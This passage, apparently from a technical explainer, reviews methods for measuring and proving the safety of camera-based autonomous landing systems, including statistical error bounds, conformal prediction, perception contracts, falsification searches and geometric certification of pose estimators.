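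Using simulated images to measure the error is riskier. Daedalean trained its network on both real and simulated images, and Balduzzi and colleagues list its errors on images held back from training. The figures below, from a snapshot of the network taken during training, show its vertical error, in pixels, in locating the vanishing point, where the lines of the runway's edges meet.

| Images held back | Median error | Error exceeded in 5% of images |
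|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| Real, random frames from flights used in training | 1.6 | 16.8 |
| Real, runways never used in training | 16.8 | 292.4 |

An engineer who tested only on simulated images would have underestimated the median error on real images by a factor of three, and by a factor of more than thirty on new runways. The second row is also misleading, because a random frame may have been recorded a fraction of a second before or after one in the training set.

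### How many images are enough

Solving Hoeffding's inequality for the number of samples gives

n = ln(1/δ)/(2ε²)

where δ is again the accepted risk of a wrong bound and ε is the gap between the measured rate and the guaranteed one. The landing study's 34,500 samples follow from δ = 0.1% and ε = 1%. Extra confidence is cheap, since lowering δ to one in a million only doubles n. Extra precision is expensive, since halving ε quadruples it.

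Li and colleagues fitted their contract to the same samples on which they then measured conformance, although the inequality requires the contract to be fixed before sampling. The effect is probably small, since they used 40,000 samples and the contract has a simple shape, but measuring conformance on a fresh set of samples would remove the doubt.

For a detection rate, the Clopper–Pearson interval is usually tighter than the one from Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose a network detects the car ahead in 980 of 1,000 independent images. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 96.9% to 98.8%. Its lower end is the true detection rate at which the network would have only a 2.5% chance of detecting the car in 980 or more images, and its upper end is the rate at which it would have the same chance of detecting the car in 980 or fewer. At the same confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower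 bound of only 93.7%, because it uses the same margin for every rate, even though measured rates vary less when the true rate is near 100%.

Very low failure rates require a different calculation, because the test may contain no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% when n reaches about 3/p. To show with 95% confidence that a network fails on fewer than one image in ten million (10⁻⁷), engineers need about 30 million images without a failure. If one image fails, they need about 47 million in total.

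Labelling 30 million real images at 20 seconds each would take one person about a century. Rendering is much faster. Each of the five programs took 15 to 40 hours to produce its share of LARD 2.0, so a thousand computers could probably render 30 million images in a day or two. A failure rate measured on those images would apply only to rendered images.

### Why frames are not independent trials

All these calculations assume independent trials, but consecutive video frames are nearly the same picture. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the network's errors took about 3 seconds to become uncorrelated, on average over the approaches in the training data. The camera took six images a second, so a 90-second approach gives 540 images but only about 30 independent ones.

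Even 30 is probably too many, because the calculation first subtracts the average error of the whole approach, so it ignores any error that stays constant from start to finish. Such an error occurred in one test approach, where the database contained a slightly wrong runway width and the system underestimated both its distance and its height. Low sun or worn markings can also affect every image of an approach.

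How much a test can show depends greatly on what counts as one trial. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) evaluates a runway detector on 683 real images from 38 approaches at 10 airports absent from the training data. Suppose a detector made no serious mistake on any of these images. The table gives the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence.

| What counts as one trial | Number of trials | Highest compatible failure rate |
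|---|---|---|
| An image | 683 | 0.4% of images |
| An approach | 38 | 7.6% of approaches |
| An airport | 10 | 26% of airports |

The first row is wrong unless the images are independent. The last row is the relevant one for judging whether the system will work at a new airport, and more images from the same ten airports would not improve that row's figure.

### Conformal prediction

The methods above start from a fixed limit on the error and bound how often the network exceeds it. In conformal prediction, the engineer instead chooses a probability, and the method returns an error limit.

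The engineer takes a calibration set of n images that were not used in training and whose true values are known, then sorts the network's errors on them from smallest to largest. For a limit that holds with probability at least 1 − α, the engineer picks the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 images and α = 1%, this is the 990th error, the tenth largest. The error on the next image has at least a 99% probability of staying within that limit.

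The method requires no knowledge of the network or of how its errors are distributed, but the new image must be exchangeable with the old ones, which means that all orders of the 1,000 images are equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Yang and Pavone applied the method to keypoints and converted the resulting image regions into a set of possible poses.

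The 99% is an average over all images. The limit could hold on every image in clear weather and fail on every image in a kind of fog that makes up 1% of the data. Separate limits for separate regions, like those of Waite and colleagues, reduce this problem but need enough calibration images in each region. Very small risks are also impractical to guarantee, because α = 10⁻⁷ requires about ten million calibration images. With fewer images, the required rank is higher than that of the largest error.

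The guarantee also covers only one image at a time. Over the 540 images of an approach, a 1% risk per image allows about five violations on average. An engineer can instead treat each approach as a single example and record its largest error. The limit then covers all the images of a new approach, and only whole approaches have to be exchangeable, but the calibration set has to contain 999 approaches instead of 999 images.

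A change of weather, camera or airport can break exchangeability, and so can using the network's estimates to guide the aircraft. If human pilots flew the calibration approaches, the images were taken along their flight paths. The network's errors can take the aircraft off those paths, to places where the images and the errors may be different.

### How a correct measurement can mislead

An average can hide the states in which the network is worst. When Balduzzi and colleagues calculated statistical limits for their network's errors, they left out one runway where the errors were biased, because including it would have skewed the rest of the analysis. They disclose the omission and meant the calculation only as an illustration, but the resulting limits do not cover a runway where they knew the network was unreliable.

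Measuring each region separately avoids this but takes much more data. In the lane-keeping study by Astorga and colleagues, 24,144 images covered 40 regions, about 600 per region. At 99.9% confidence per region, Hoeffding's inequality leaves a gap of 7.6 percentage points between the measured rate and the guaranteed one. Reducing the gap to one point in every region would take about 1.4 million images.

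The measured rate also depends on which states the engineer samples. In the landing study, the contract contained 92.4% of the estimates in the data used to build it, but 98.6% of those from 30 simulated landings. The network did better in the simulated landings, but it could as easily have done worse. LARD 2.0 draws its poses evenly from the whole domain, so an aircraft at the edge of the permitted range counts as much as one on the centre line, which is far more common in real landings.

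A dataset cannot measure errors in conditions it does not contain. Chigot and colleagues trained a detector on real daytime images, and its average precision fell from 58.6 to 15.2 when they tested it on night images. Adding simulated night images to the training data raised the night score to about 43. During Daedalean's evening flight, FAA pilots could see a runway that the system did not detect. On another flight, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway. Valentin, Katz and colleagues note in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) that the network's uncertainty estimates are reliable only on data for which it generalises well, so its confidence may not reveal such errors.

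An error measurement applies only to one network with one set of weights, so it is no longer valid after retraining. If engineers add the failed test images to the training data, they need new test images for the new network. Comparing several networks on one test set takes fewer additional samples. For 100 candidates chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 57,600 samples, instead of 34,500 for one network. But this calculation is invalid if the engineers use each candidate's score to design the next. Daedalean's procedure is to set some recordings aside right after a flight and label them only when the final network is ready. The company did not prepare such a test set for the FAA project, so its published error figures come from images that had already guided the network's design.

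## Proving a landing safe from a measured error bound

Once engineers have measured how large the errors in a network's estimates get, they can try to prove that the vehicle stays safe as long as the errors are no larger than that. Li and colleagues did this for their prototype landing system, and their study also shows how hard it is to base such a proof on measured errors.

### From runway corners to a pose

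In the prototype, the keypoint detector is a U-Net, a type of network that labels individual pixels. The perspective-n-point solver then fits a camera pose to the keypoints. Let Pᵢ be the recorded position of keypoint i on the ground and uᵢ its position in the image. The solver looks for the rotation Q and shift c that minimise

Σᵢ |uᵢ − π(Q Pᵢ + c)|²

Q and c convert ground coordinates into coordinates relative to the camera, and π is the pinhole projection onto the image. A pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation, and each keypoint gives two equations, one for its row in the image and one for its column. Three keypoints are therefore the minimum, but up to four different poses can fit them, so solvers normally use at least four keypoints, which the corners of the runway provide.

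The solver has no learned components, and it gives the right pose if the keypoints are right. But it fits all six unknowns together, so a single misplaced corner can shift the distance, height and heading at once.

The controller compares the estimated pose with a reference point that moves down the 3° path at 10 m/s, then sets the aircraft's turn rate, pitch rate and acceleration to reduce the difference. Li and colleagues describe the aircraft by six variables: three coordinates, heading, pitch and speed. The camera pipeline estimates all of them except speed.

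### How DaRePC refines a contract

The algorithm of Li and colleagues, DaRePC (data and requirement guided refinement of perception contracts), looks for a contract that meets both the conformance and the correctness condition, and for the environments in which it does so. It starts with a box of starting states, a range of environments and one "nominal" environment in which the aircraft is known to land safely. Then it repeats these steps:

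1. *Learn a contract.* The algorithm draws random states and environments, renders the images and runs the real perception code on them. Ordinary regression fits the average estimate for each true state, which becomes the centre of the permitted set. Quantile regression then fits a radius around that centre.
2. *Compute the reachable set.* Verse, a software library for this purpose, starts from the whole box. At each time step it allows every estimate in the contract, works out the resulting commands and encloses all the states they could lead to.
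3. *Compare it with the corridor.* If the reachable set stays inside the corridor throughout, the proof for this box is complete. If at some moment the set lies entirely outside, every run from the box fails, and the algorithm returns the box and the environments as a counterexample.
4. *Refine.* If the set lies partly outside, either some runs really fail or the enclosure is too crude to tell. The algorithm splits the box in two, discards environments in which the estimates were far from the truth, learns a new contract and tries again.

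Quantile regression differs from ordinary regression in how it penalises misses. To make the radius cover 91% of the sampled errors, it applies a penalty of 0.91 for each metre by which the radius falls short of an error and 0.09 for each metre by which it exceeds one. The curve with the smallest total penalty has 91% of the errors below it. Because the centre is fitted separately, a consistent bias does not inflate the radius. Suppose that at a true distance of 1,000 m the estimates average 1,020 m and 91% of them lie within 30 m of that average. The contract then permits estimates from 990 to 1,050 m. A contract centred on the true distance would need a radius of about 50 m to include the same estimates.

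Li and colleagues prove that the refinement always ends with a proof or a counterexample if two conditions hold. The system must be safe or unsafe by some margin, however small, and the contract must converge to the network's actual estimates as the environments shrink towards the nominal one. They checked the second condition on 80,000 images. The share of estimates inside the contract rose from 85.9% at the start to 87.5% after three rounds of discarding environments and 89.1% after six, even though each of these contracts lay inside the previous one. Some rise was expected because each round discards images with large errors.

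The algorithm is guaranteed to terminate, but it may first discard environments until little more than the nominal one is left. A proof that holds for only one brightness and one position of the sun would be of no use to an airline, so the result has to be judged by how much of the original range of environments remains.

### Light, sun and glare

In the landing study, the starting box is 10 m long, 10 m wide and 4 m high, and the heading varies by less than 0.06° to either side. The environment has two parameters, ambient light and the sun's angle to the runway. Ambient light runs from 0.2 to 1.2 on the simulator's scale, nominally 1.0. A spotlight represents the sun, and its angle runs from −6° to 34°, nominally 0°.

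Li and colleagues wanted at least 90% of estimates to conform. After 12 refinements, DaRePC found the contract that contained 92.4% of the samples, and a set of environments for which the reachable set stayed in the corridor. The 30 successful landings mentioned earlier were in those environments. In the environments the algorithm had discarded, the aircraft left the corridor in 8 of 10 simulations. The algorithm discards an environment when the proof fails there, but the landing can still succeed, as it did in the other two simulations.

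For a larger starting box, 30 m long and 40 m high, the algorithm returned a counterexample instead. After splitting the box five times and shrinking the environments eight times, it isolated a group of starts from which all 30 simulated landings failed.

The remaining environments form an irregularly shaped set. Many with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15 are excluded, as one might expect. But so is a region with near-nominal ambient light, between 0.95 and 1.1, and the sun at 14° to 23°, because the glare makes the runway too bright for the network to find the keypoints. The system works with the sun at the same angles and ambient light of only 0.4 to 0.6, because the sunlight makes up for the dimness.

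Safety depends on the combination of sun angle and ambient light, so separate limits on each would describe the operational design domain badly. A minimum of 0.6 for ambient light would exclude some good conditions and still admit the glare. A pilot or an onboard computer would need to know which combinations are safe, as well as the current sun angle and ambient light. The sun's angle can be calculated from the time, place and heading. Ambient light is harder to determine because 0.6 is a rendering parameter, and somebody would have to relate it to the reading of a real light meter.

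### Fourteen stray estimates in each approach

The proof rule requires every estimate in a run to lie within the contract. In the 30 safe simulations, only 98.6% of estimates did, which leaves about 14 outside it in each approach of 1,000 images. The simulations meant to support the proof's conclusion therefore do not satisfy its premise.

An article in Nautilus explains perception contracts using the example of an unreliable speedometer. A driver who knows the speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 mph can avoid speeding by keeping the reading at least 5 mph below the limit. In the landing system, the perception error exceeds its bound in about one of every 70 readings.

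If stray estimates were independent, only about one approach in a million would contain none. They probably come in clusters, so more approaches would contain none, but the clusters are more dangerous. When fourteen stray estimates are scattered over an approach, the next good estimate corrects each one, but fourteen in a row would leave the aircraft without a permitted estimate for about 3 seconds.

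One of the 30 runs left the computed reachable set but stayed in the corridor. Li and colleagues attribute this to the imperfect conformance. The other 29 probably stayed in the set because the calculation allows the worst permitted error at every step, while real errors vary and partly cancel. This leaves some margin, but the proof does not establish how many estimates can fall outside the error bound before that margin is used up.

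The gap is more obvious in the study's second example, in which a drone uses a camera and a different estimation method to fly through a series of gates in fog and light of varying strength. The network was so sensitive that Li and colleagues lowered the required conformance to 70%. After 23 refinements, they proved safety using a contract that contained 72.4% of the sampled estimates. All 20 simulations in the environments that remained were safe, and 19 of 20 outside them failed. The environments were well chosen, but the proof cannot explain why the drone got through, because its premise was false for more than a quarter of the sampled estimates.

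Guaranteeing a whole approach requires far higher conformance per image. Geng and colleagues describe the usual workaround, which is to divide the total permitted risk α by the number of time steps T. For a 1% risk over 1,000 images, each estimate may have at most a 0.00001 probability of falling outside the error bound, so 99.999% must conform. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent images, with every estimate inside the bound.

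Treating each approach as one example requires fewer simulations. Suppose Li and colleagues multiplied every radius in the contract by the smallest factor that makes the contract contain all 30,000 estimates from the 30 simulations. By the ranking argument of conformal prediction, a new approach from the same distribution would then stay within the enlarged contract from start to finish with a probability of at least 30/31, or 96.8%. If Verse could still prove that the reachable set stays inside the corridor with the larger radii, the two results would give a complete guarantee that a new landing is safe with a probability of at least 96.8%. That is far below the aviation target, and the proof might well fail with the larger radii.

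Li and colleagues have proved that the modelled aircraft lands safely if every estimate conforms, and they have measured that most estimates do. The direct evidence for safe landings is the 30 successful simulations. There is much stronger evidence that the method is already good at finding conditions in which the system should not be used. If the lighting made no difference, the chance that all eight failures would fall among the ten discarded cases would be less than one in a million.

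The researchers call for methods to detect when images no longer come from the distribution they sampled. They note that the contract cannot serve directly as an alarm in flight, where the true state is unknown, and they had not yet tried the method on real hardware. The aircraft model also limits the result. It includes no wind, and it flies at 10 m/s, about a third of the approach speed of a small training aeroplane, whereas a faster aircraft would travel further on each bad estimate.

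### Later work on the same system

The 2025 follow-up on Lyapunov contracts replaces the reachable set with a Lyapunov function V, which measures how far the aircraft is from where it should be. Li and colleagues define V as half the squared position error plus a term for orientation error. Their target region is V ≤ 6.48, which keeps the position error within 3.6 m because ½ × 3.6² = 6.48. If V decreases in every state outside this region, for every estimate that the contract permits, an aircraft inside the region cannot leave it. They divide the state space into a fine grid and use CROWN, a tool that computes guaranteed bounds on a function, to check this condition in each cell.

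The proof covers a whole region of states instead of one small starting box, but it gives only a weak guarantee of how quickly an aircraft outside the target returns to it. The required rate of decrease is only 0.001 per second. At that rate, a correctly oriented aircraft 4 m off the path (V = 8) would need 25 minutes to reach the target, while the approach lasts less than four minutes. The real controller is probably much faster. For landing, the useful part of the result is that an aircraft that starts within the target stays there.

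This version also takes orientation from gyroscopes, so the camera supplies only the position. Li and colleagues used simulated scenes and Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare with varying light and snow. The algorithm found a contract and a set of stable environments for both kinds of image. They still measure conformance by sampling, with the same inequality as before, so some estimates can still fall outside the contract.

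*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, which Mitra co-wrote, addresses the problem of a changed distribution. Its model of perception gives a range for the probability of each error instead of ruling errors out. A model checker computes the highest probability of failure, β, over all those ranges. The researchers then collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that the true error rates there still lie within the ranges. This lets them state with confidence 1 − γ that the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. When conditions change, the confidence drops, whereas a contract would no longer apply. The researchers have so far tried the method on an artificial route-following task and on Mountain Car, but not on a landing.

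Sampling might eventually be unnecessary for part of the problem. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) computes the set of all images a camera could record as its pose varies over a continuous range. It works on scenes made of Gaussian splats, which are soft coloured blobs fitted to photographs of a real place. If a verification tool could bound the network's estimates over that whole set, engineers could prove conformance for the scene. They would still have to show that the splats look enough like the runway.

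*FalconWing* (2025) describes ten real autonomous landing trials with an ultra-light indoor aircraft. When the researchers replayed the ten starts in simulation, a controller that knew the true state touched down 0.15 m from the centre line on average, and the camera-based controller landed 0.37 m away. Both landed successfully every time in simulation, but these tests come with no safety proof. Miao and colleagues invert the contract so that a vehicle can use it while driving.

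### Searching for a failed landing

In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023) tried to make a similar system fail rather than prove it safe. The system flies a simulated Beechcraft Baron, a light twin-engined aircraft, over the last 800 m to a runway at Ann Arbor. A network draws a box around the runway, and a conventional program matches the image inside the box with stored reference images to find the runway's corners. One perspective-n-point solver then computes the aircraft's position, and another computes its orientation.

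The safety requirement limits speed, sideways drift, rate of descent and distance from the ideal path. For instance, the aircraft must stay within 0.7° of the 3° glide path, drift sideways at no more than 1.5 m/s and never climb. Shoouri and colleagues compared these limits with recordings of two real flights, a regional jet and a Cessna. Both broke the speed limits, and the jet also broke the height limit at the very end. The researchers suspect the recordings were noisy and describe their numbers as rough estimates. An approach that violates the limits is therefore untidy but not necessarily dangerous.

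They first gave the controller the true state and used Breach, a falsification tool, to add noise to one quantity at a time. They raised the permitted noise until Breach found a violation. The table compares the largest noise at which Breach found no violation with the camera system's average error during a landing.

| Quantity | Largest noise without a violation | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to runway | 15% of distance | 4.4 m |
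| Sideways position | 6.5 m | 0.28 m |
| Height | 16% of height | 0.69 m |
| Pitch | 6° | 0.06° |
| Roll | 2° | 0.07° |
| Heading | 2.5° | 0.04° |

The system appears to have a wide margin, and the landings that started on the glide path met the requirement. But the limits give much weaker assurance than a contract would. Breach tested only five noise signals at each level. If these had been chosen at random, five passes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a violation rate of up to 45%. The noise also affected one quantity at a time, while a misplaced runway corner disturbs several together.

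Height poses a further problem at the end of the approach phase, 5 m above the ground, where the 16% error limit is only 0.8 m. The error averages 0.69 m but has a standard deviation of 1.07 m, so it will often exceed that limit unless it shrinks on the way down. Replacing the camera's height with a corrected barometer reading cut the average error to 0.03 m, which is probably the most useful design change in the study.

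Shoouri and colleagues then varied the starting position over a grid of 441 points, up to 10 m from the glide path vertically and sideways. They flew each start twice, once with the true state and once with the camera. With the true state, the aircraft tolerated sideways offsets from −6 to 7 m and vertical offsets from −9 to 8 m. With the camera, the ranges shrank to −4 to 6 m and −7 to 6 m, about 40% less area. Failures that occurred even with the true state are due to the controller, while those that occurred only with the camera are due to perception.

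In some of the camera's failures, the control loop made the aircraft swing so violently that the runway left the image, and the system had nothing to estimate from. A fixed set of photographs taken near the glide path would not include this failure. The six-variable model in the 2023 proof could not fully represent it either, because the model leaves out roll and so cannot show the runway leaving the image when the aircraft banks.

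A search can use the complete flight simulator and the unmodified software, including the filter that carries information from one image to the next. Each failure it finds is a concrete flight that an engineer can replay, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about conformance. But successful landings from 441 starting points would prove nothing about the points between them. The proof by Li and colleagues covers every point in its starting box, but it uses a simpler model of the aircraft and relies on a premise that the network does not quite meet. Too short a search makes a system look safer than it is, whereas a crude reachable set makes it look more dangerous. It is sensible to search first, because a single bad landing can show that the system is unsafe before an engineer spends days trying to prove otherwise.

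## Proving a landing safe from the geometry of the camera

The landing proof by Li and colleagues depends on a measured premise because nobody has an exact formula for the images a camera will record. For a runway, engineers can write down much of that formula. A runway is nearly flat, its position is on record, and international standards fix the shape and size of its markings. The pinhole relation then gives the position of every painted edge in the image for any camera pose. A proof based on this relation can cover every pose in a range, including poses nobody has sampled.

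Road scenes are much harder to model this way. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, note that geometric models work well for runway landing and lane keeping but poorly in unstructured surroundings. The vehicle ahead may be a van or a loaded trailer, a pedestrian's outline changes with every step, and a parked car can hide part of either. Road signs are an exception because they are flat and standardised, and two of the studies below use one as a test object.

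Even for a runway, the formula predicts where the edges appear in the image but not their brightness, which depends on light, weather and wear. The geometric methods therefore use binary images, in which a pixel is 1 if it contains part of a marking and 0 otherwise.

### Writing the camera as a neural network

Tools that verify neural networks cannot analyze a camera. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) therefore wrote the camera as a neural network too, with weights calculated from geometry instead of learned, and joined it to the network that controls the aircraft. The combined network takes the aircraft's state and returns a command, so an existing tool can bound the commands over a range of states.

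The main obstacle is that the pinhole relation divides by distance. The verification tools work on networks of ReLU neurons, which output max(x, 0). Such networks can represent only piecewise-linear functions, so they cannot represent this division exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore replaced the aircraft's height and distance with coordinates consisting of the image positions of the two ends of a runway edge, (ζ₁, ζ₂) and (ζ₃, ζ₄), and ζ₅ = ζ₁ζ₄ − ζ₂ζ₃. The division now happens in the conversion between coordinates, outside the network.

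The camera network only has to decide which pixels the runway edge crosses. The edge crosses one side of a pixel if its two ends lie on opposite sides of that line, and the two corners of the pixel lie on opposite sides of the runway edge. Each condition compares the signs of two numbers, a and b, that are linear in the new coordinates. Two numbers have the same sign when

|a + b| = |a| + |b|

and |x| equals max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), so ReLU neurons can make the comparison exactly. The complete test takes 68 neurons per pixel for each runway edge.

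For an image of 16 × 16 pixels, modelling the camera takes 17,408 neurons per edge. The controller has only two layers of 128 neurons, so the camera model makes up most of the combined network. At 640 × 480 pixels, the same construction would need about 21 million neurons per edge.

To verify the landing, Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the space of image coordinates into 4,096 cubes. They used the safety requirement to calculate how far the command anywhere in a cube could differ from the command at its centre before the aircraft might reach an unsafe state. The limit was 1.1 radians per second of pitch. A verification tool then checked that the combined network stayed within this limit, which took an average of 76 seconds per cube. At that rate, all 4,096 cubes would take about three and a half days. The researchers report times for 100 random cubes and for the first 500, and they found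 the network safe.

This proof does not sample the network's errors, but its result is weak. An allowance of 1.1 radians per second is 63° of pitch per second, which no airliner could survive, so the requirement must have been very easy to meet. The aircraft only had to avoid one unsafe region, 800 m along the runway axis and 200 m up, with a pitch of about 57°, and the check looked only 20 steps, or two seconds, ahead. The modelled aircraft flies at a constant 25 m/s, always points along the runway and meets no wind. Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge that their camera model has no noise and that the method scales badly with the number of pixels.

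### Enclosing the true pose

Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, present a method that uses no neural network and computes, from a single image, a set of poses guaranteed to contain the true one. The method replaces the learned estimator, so an engineer who keeps a network gets no proof about it, although any estimate outside the set must be wrong.

The images come from an event camera, which reports changes in brightness at each pixel and is very sensitive to edges. The method also needs a target of known shape, such as the runway number or the stripes at the start of the runway, described as a set of flat polygons. Before the flight, a computer divides the six-dimensional space of poses into boxes. For each box, it computes an envelope containing every pixel the target could light from any pose in the box.

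A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose the camera points straight along the runway and only two quantities are unknown, the distance d to the near end of the runway and the camera's offset x to the right of the centre line. The runway is 45 m wide and the focal length is 1000 pixels. Counted from the middle of the image, the two near corners appear at columns

left = 1000(−22.5 − x)/d and right = 1000(22.5 − x)/d

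In the box where d runs from 1,000 to 1,250 m and x from −2.5 to 2.5 m, the left corner can appear anywhere from column −25 to −16, and the right corner anywhere from 16 to 25. The near edge of the runway can therefore light only the 51 columns from −25 to 25.

If the edge lights a pixel in column 28 of the real image, no pose in this box could have produced it, and the computer discards the box. Suppose instead that the lit columns run from −22 to 19. Each corner lies within half a pixel of the centre of its column, so the runway is between 40 and 42 pixels wide, and d must be between 1,071 and 1,125 m. The same limits put x between 1.1 and 2.2 m. The image has narrowed the range of possible distances from 250 m to 54 m, and the range of sideways positions from 5 m to 1.1 m.

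The sideways result depends on knowing exactly where the camera points. At this distance, turning the camera by 0.06° shifts both corners by one pixel, and so does moving it 1.1 m sideways, so the two corners alone are not enough to tell a turn from a sideways move. Markings at other distances make it possible to tell them apart, because a sideways move shifts near markings more in the image than distant ones.

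The full method does the same with all six unknowns. It describes each box by six factors that range from −1 to 1, and writes the possible positions of each corner of the target in terms of the same factors. Each corner must lie in one of the lit pixels within its possible region, which puts a linear limit on the factors, widened to cover the error from ignoring curvature. The certified set is the part of the surviving boxes that satisfies the limits from all the corners.

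Ladner and colleagues tested the method on simulated runway markings at 200 × 200 pixels, with 100 random poses between 50 and 350 m away. They also tested it on 138 real images of a slow-vehicle sign, taken from 0.5 to 1.5 m away at 640 × 480 pixels. The table gives averages.

| Target | Boxes | Boxes left after discarding | Share of pose space left at the end | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
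| Runway number 30 | 5,979 | 42 | 0.16% | 2.8 s |
| Runway letter R | 3,966 | 29 | 0.30% | 2.1 s |
| Runway stripes | 1,405 | 31 | 0.64% | 2.1 s |
| Road sign, raw image | 666 | 89 | 5.5% | 3.4 s |
| Road sign, noise removed | 666 | 49 | 1.2% | 2.1 s |

Because the volume has six dimensions, even a small remaining share can leave a wide range for each unknown. Halving the range of every unknown leaves only 1.6% of the volume. If the reduction to 0.16% were spread evenly, each unknown would keep about 34% of its original range, which for distance is roughly 100 m out of 300 m. Typical images probably give narrower ranges, because the results vary so much that a few poor ones dominate the average. The sets were tightest close to the runway, since images from far away look much alike.

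The times are for a laptop running MATLAB, and Ladner and colleagues expect a faster language and a graphics processor to shorten them. With the current times, an aircraft flying at 70 m/s would travel 150 to 200 m before the computation finished. The researchers also suggest that a navigation system could intersect each new set with the one predicted from the last, since the aircraft's position a moment earlier is roughly known, but they have not tried this.

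The true pose was in the certified set for every image, simulated or real. The proof guarantees this whenever its assumptions hold, so the real images mainly test the assumptions. The proof assumes that the target is fully visible, that noise changes at most 1% of the pixels, a limit Ladner and colleagues chose after examining their data, and that noise never erases the target's edges. Fog or worn paint could erase those edges, and the computer might then discard the box that contains the true pose and return a wrong one without warning.

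### A trained estimator with a certified error

In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) return to a learned estimator and prove a limit on its error. Their geometric generative model is a calculated camera network like the one in *NNLander-VeriF*, extended to all six dimensions of pose and to targets made of many polygons. For runway markings with 19 polygons, its largest layer has 47 million nodes at 640 × 480 pixels. The model is needed only before deployment, to produce training images and certify the trained estimator.

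Only the image generator is correct by construction. The estimator is an ordinary convolutional network that learns from the generated images, and its guarantee comes from testing it on a dense grid of poses and bounding what can happen in between:

largest error ≤ (δ + η)(L_C L_E + 1) + ε

Here ε is the largest error at any grid point and η is the spacing of the grid. L_C limits how much the image changes as the camera moves, and L_E limits how much the estimate changes as the image changes. δ is the greatest distance between two poses that give the same image. Any true pose lies close to a grid point, so its image and estimate are close to those of that grid point, where the error is known.

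For the runway markings, Santa Cruz and colleagues tested 5.8 million poses and set δ to zero because no two poses gave the same image. With a spacing of 50 mm and L_E of 0.40, the limit on the position error is 50 × 1.40 + 1,963 = 2,033 mm. The corresponding limit on the orientation error is 31.5°.

These limits are very loose. The experiments used markings scaled down to 0.3 m by 0.1 m and a camera between 1.2 and 4 m away. The image stays the same if every length grows a hundredfold, so for markings 30 m wide the certified error would be 203 m at a distance of 120 to 400 m. An estimator that always reported the middle of the permitted region, regardless of the image, would never be wrong by more than 1.64 m or 20° at the original scale, which is less than the certified error. The limits for the slow-vehicle sign, 0.43 m and 21.8°, are more useful because the same constant guess could be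 wrong by 0.82 m and 45°.

Nearly all of the 2,033 mm is ε, the worst error on the grid. The median error on random poses is much smaller, at 128 mm. Training clips the network's weights to keep L_E small, which probably makes the network less accurate. The term containing L_E contributes only 20 mm, so a network with a larger L_E and a smaller worst error would probably get a better certificate.

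Another weak step in the proof is setting L_C to 1. A binary image has no such constant in the strict sense, because a pixel flips from 0 to 1 instantly however slowly the camera moves. The argument needs a limit on the change over one grid step. If the correct value for that were 10, the certified error would grow by about 0.18 m, so the flaw matters less than the size of ε.

Santa Cruz and colleagues compared their certified network with perspective-n-point solvers. On the runway markings, the best combination of solver and point-matching method had a median error of 23 mm, but it found an acceptable pose for only 89% of the images. The network returned one for every image, and its worst orientation error was 18°, compared with 23° for the solver. The solvers have the most trouble when distant markings merge in the image and the points can no longer be matched correctly.

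For scenes that contain other objects, the researchers divide the poses into small regions and, for each region, mask out every pixel where the target could not appear. This extends the guarantee to cluttered images, provided little clutter remains in the unmasked pixels. Running the estimator on all 27 masked images took 4.2 milliseconds on a graphics processor, fast enough for a camera that takes 25 images a second.

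### Why keypoints need a joint limit

In the prototype landing system of Li and colleagues, only the keypoint detector is learned, so a natural approach is to verify that network alone by showing that no keypoint moves too far when the image changes. The distance a keypoint can safely move depends on how the other keypoints move with it.

The runway is 19.6 pixels wide when the same camera views it from 2,300 m. If both edges shift one pixel to the left, the runway appears 0.06° away from its true direction. If each edge instead shifts one pixel outward, the runway appears 21.6 pixels wide, and the distance calculated from its width is 213 m too short. A separate limit on each edge must exclude the second case, and because each edge moves by one pixel in both cases, it also excludes the first.

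Earlier methods set separate limits of this kind. *From Decoupled to Coupled* replaces them with a joint limit derived from the permitted pose error, and illustrates the difference with two keypoints in a 3 × 3 pixel image. The first keypoint belongs in the centre and the second in the top left corner, and their four errors (vertical and horizontal for each) must add up to between −1 and 1. Of the 81 possible combinations of positions, 30 meet this requirement. With separate limits, each error has its own range, and every combination within those ranges must meet the requirement. In the example, the separate limits allow the first keypoint to move one pixel left or right and the second not to move at all, which covers only 3 of the 30.

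For each keypoint, the network produces a heatmap that scores every pixel, and the highest-scoring pixel becomes the estimate. The verification method first uses a reachability tool to enclose all the heatmaps that the network could produce for a given set of images. An optimisation program then searches this enclosure for a counterexample, which is a set of heatmaps whose highest-scoring pixels violate the joint limit. If it finds none, the network is robust for every image in the set. If it finds one, the result is inconclusive, because the enclosure may include heatmaps that the network would never produce.

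The experiments used photographs of a parked aircraft instead of a runway, with 23 keypoints on the aircraft's surface. The largest permitted pose error was 10° in each angle and 4, 4 and 20 m along the three axes. The table shows the share of images that passed when the researchers added a person or vehicle that did not overlap the aircraft. The test column gives the share of images for which 100 random samples revealed no violation.

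| Permitted pose error | Test | Joint proof | Separate proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 100% | 99.5% | 47.5% |
| Half | 100% | 99.0% | 0% |
| One fifth | 100% | 71.6% | 0% |
| One tenth | 88.7% | 10.3% | 0% |

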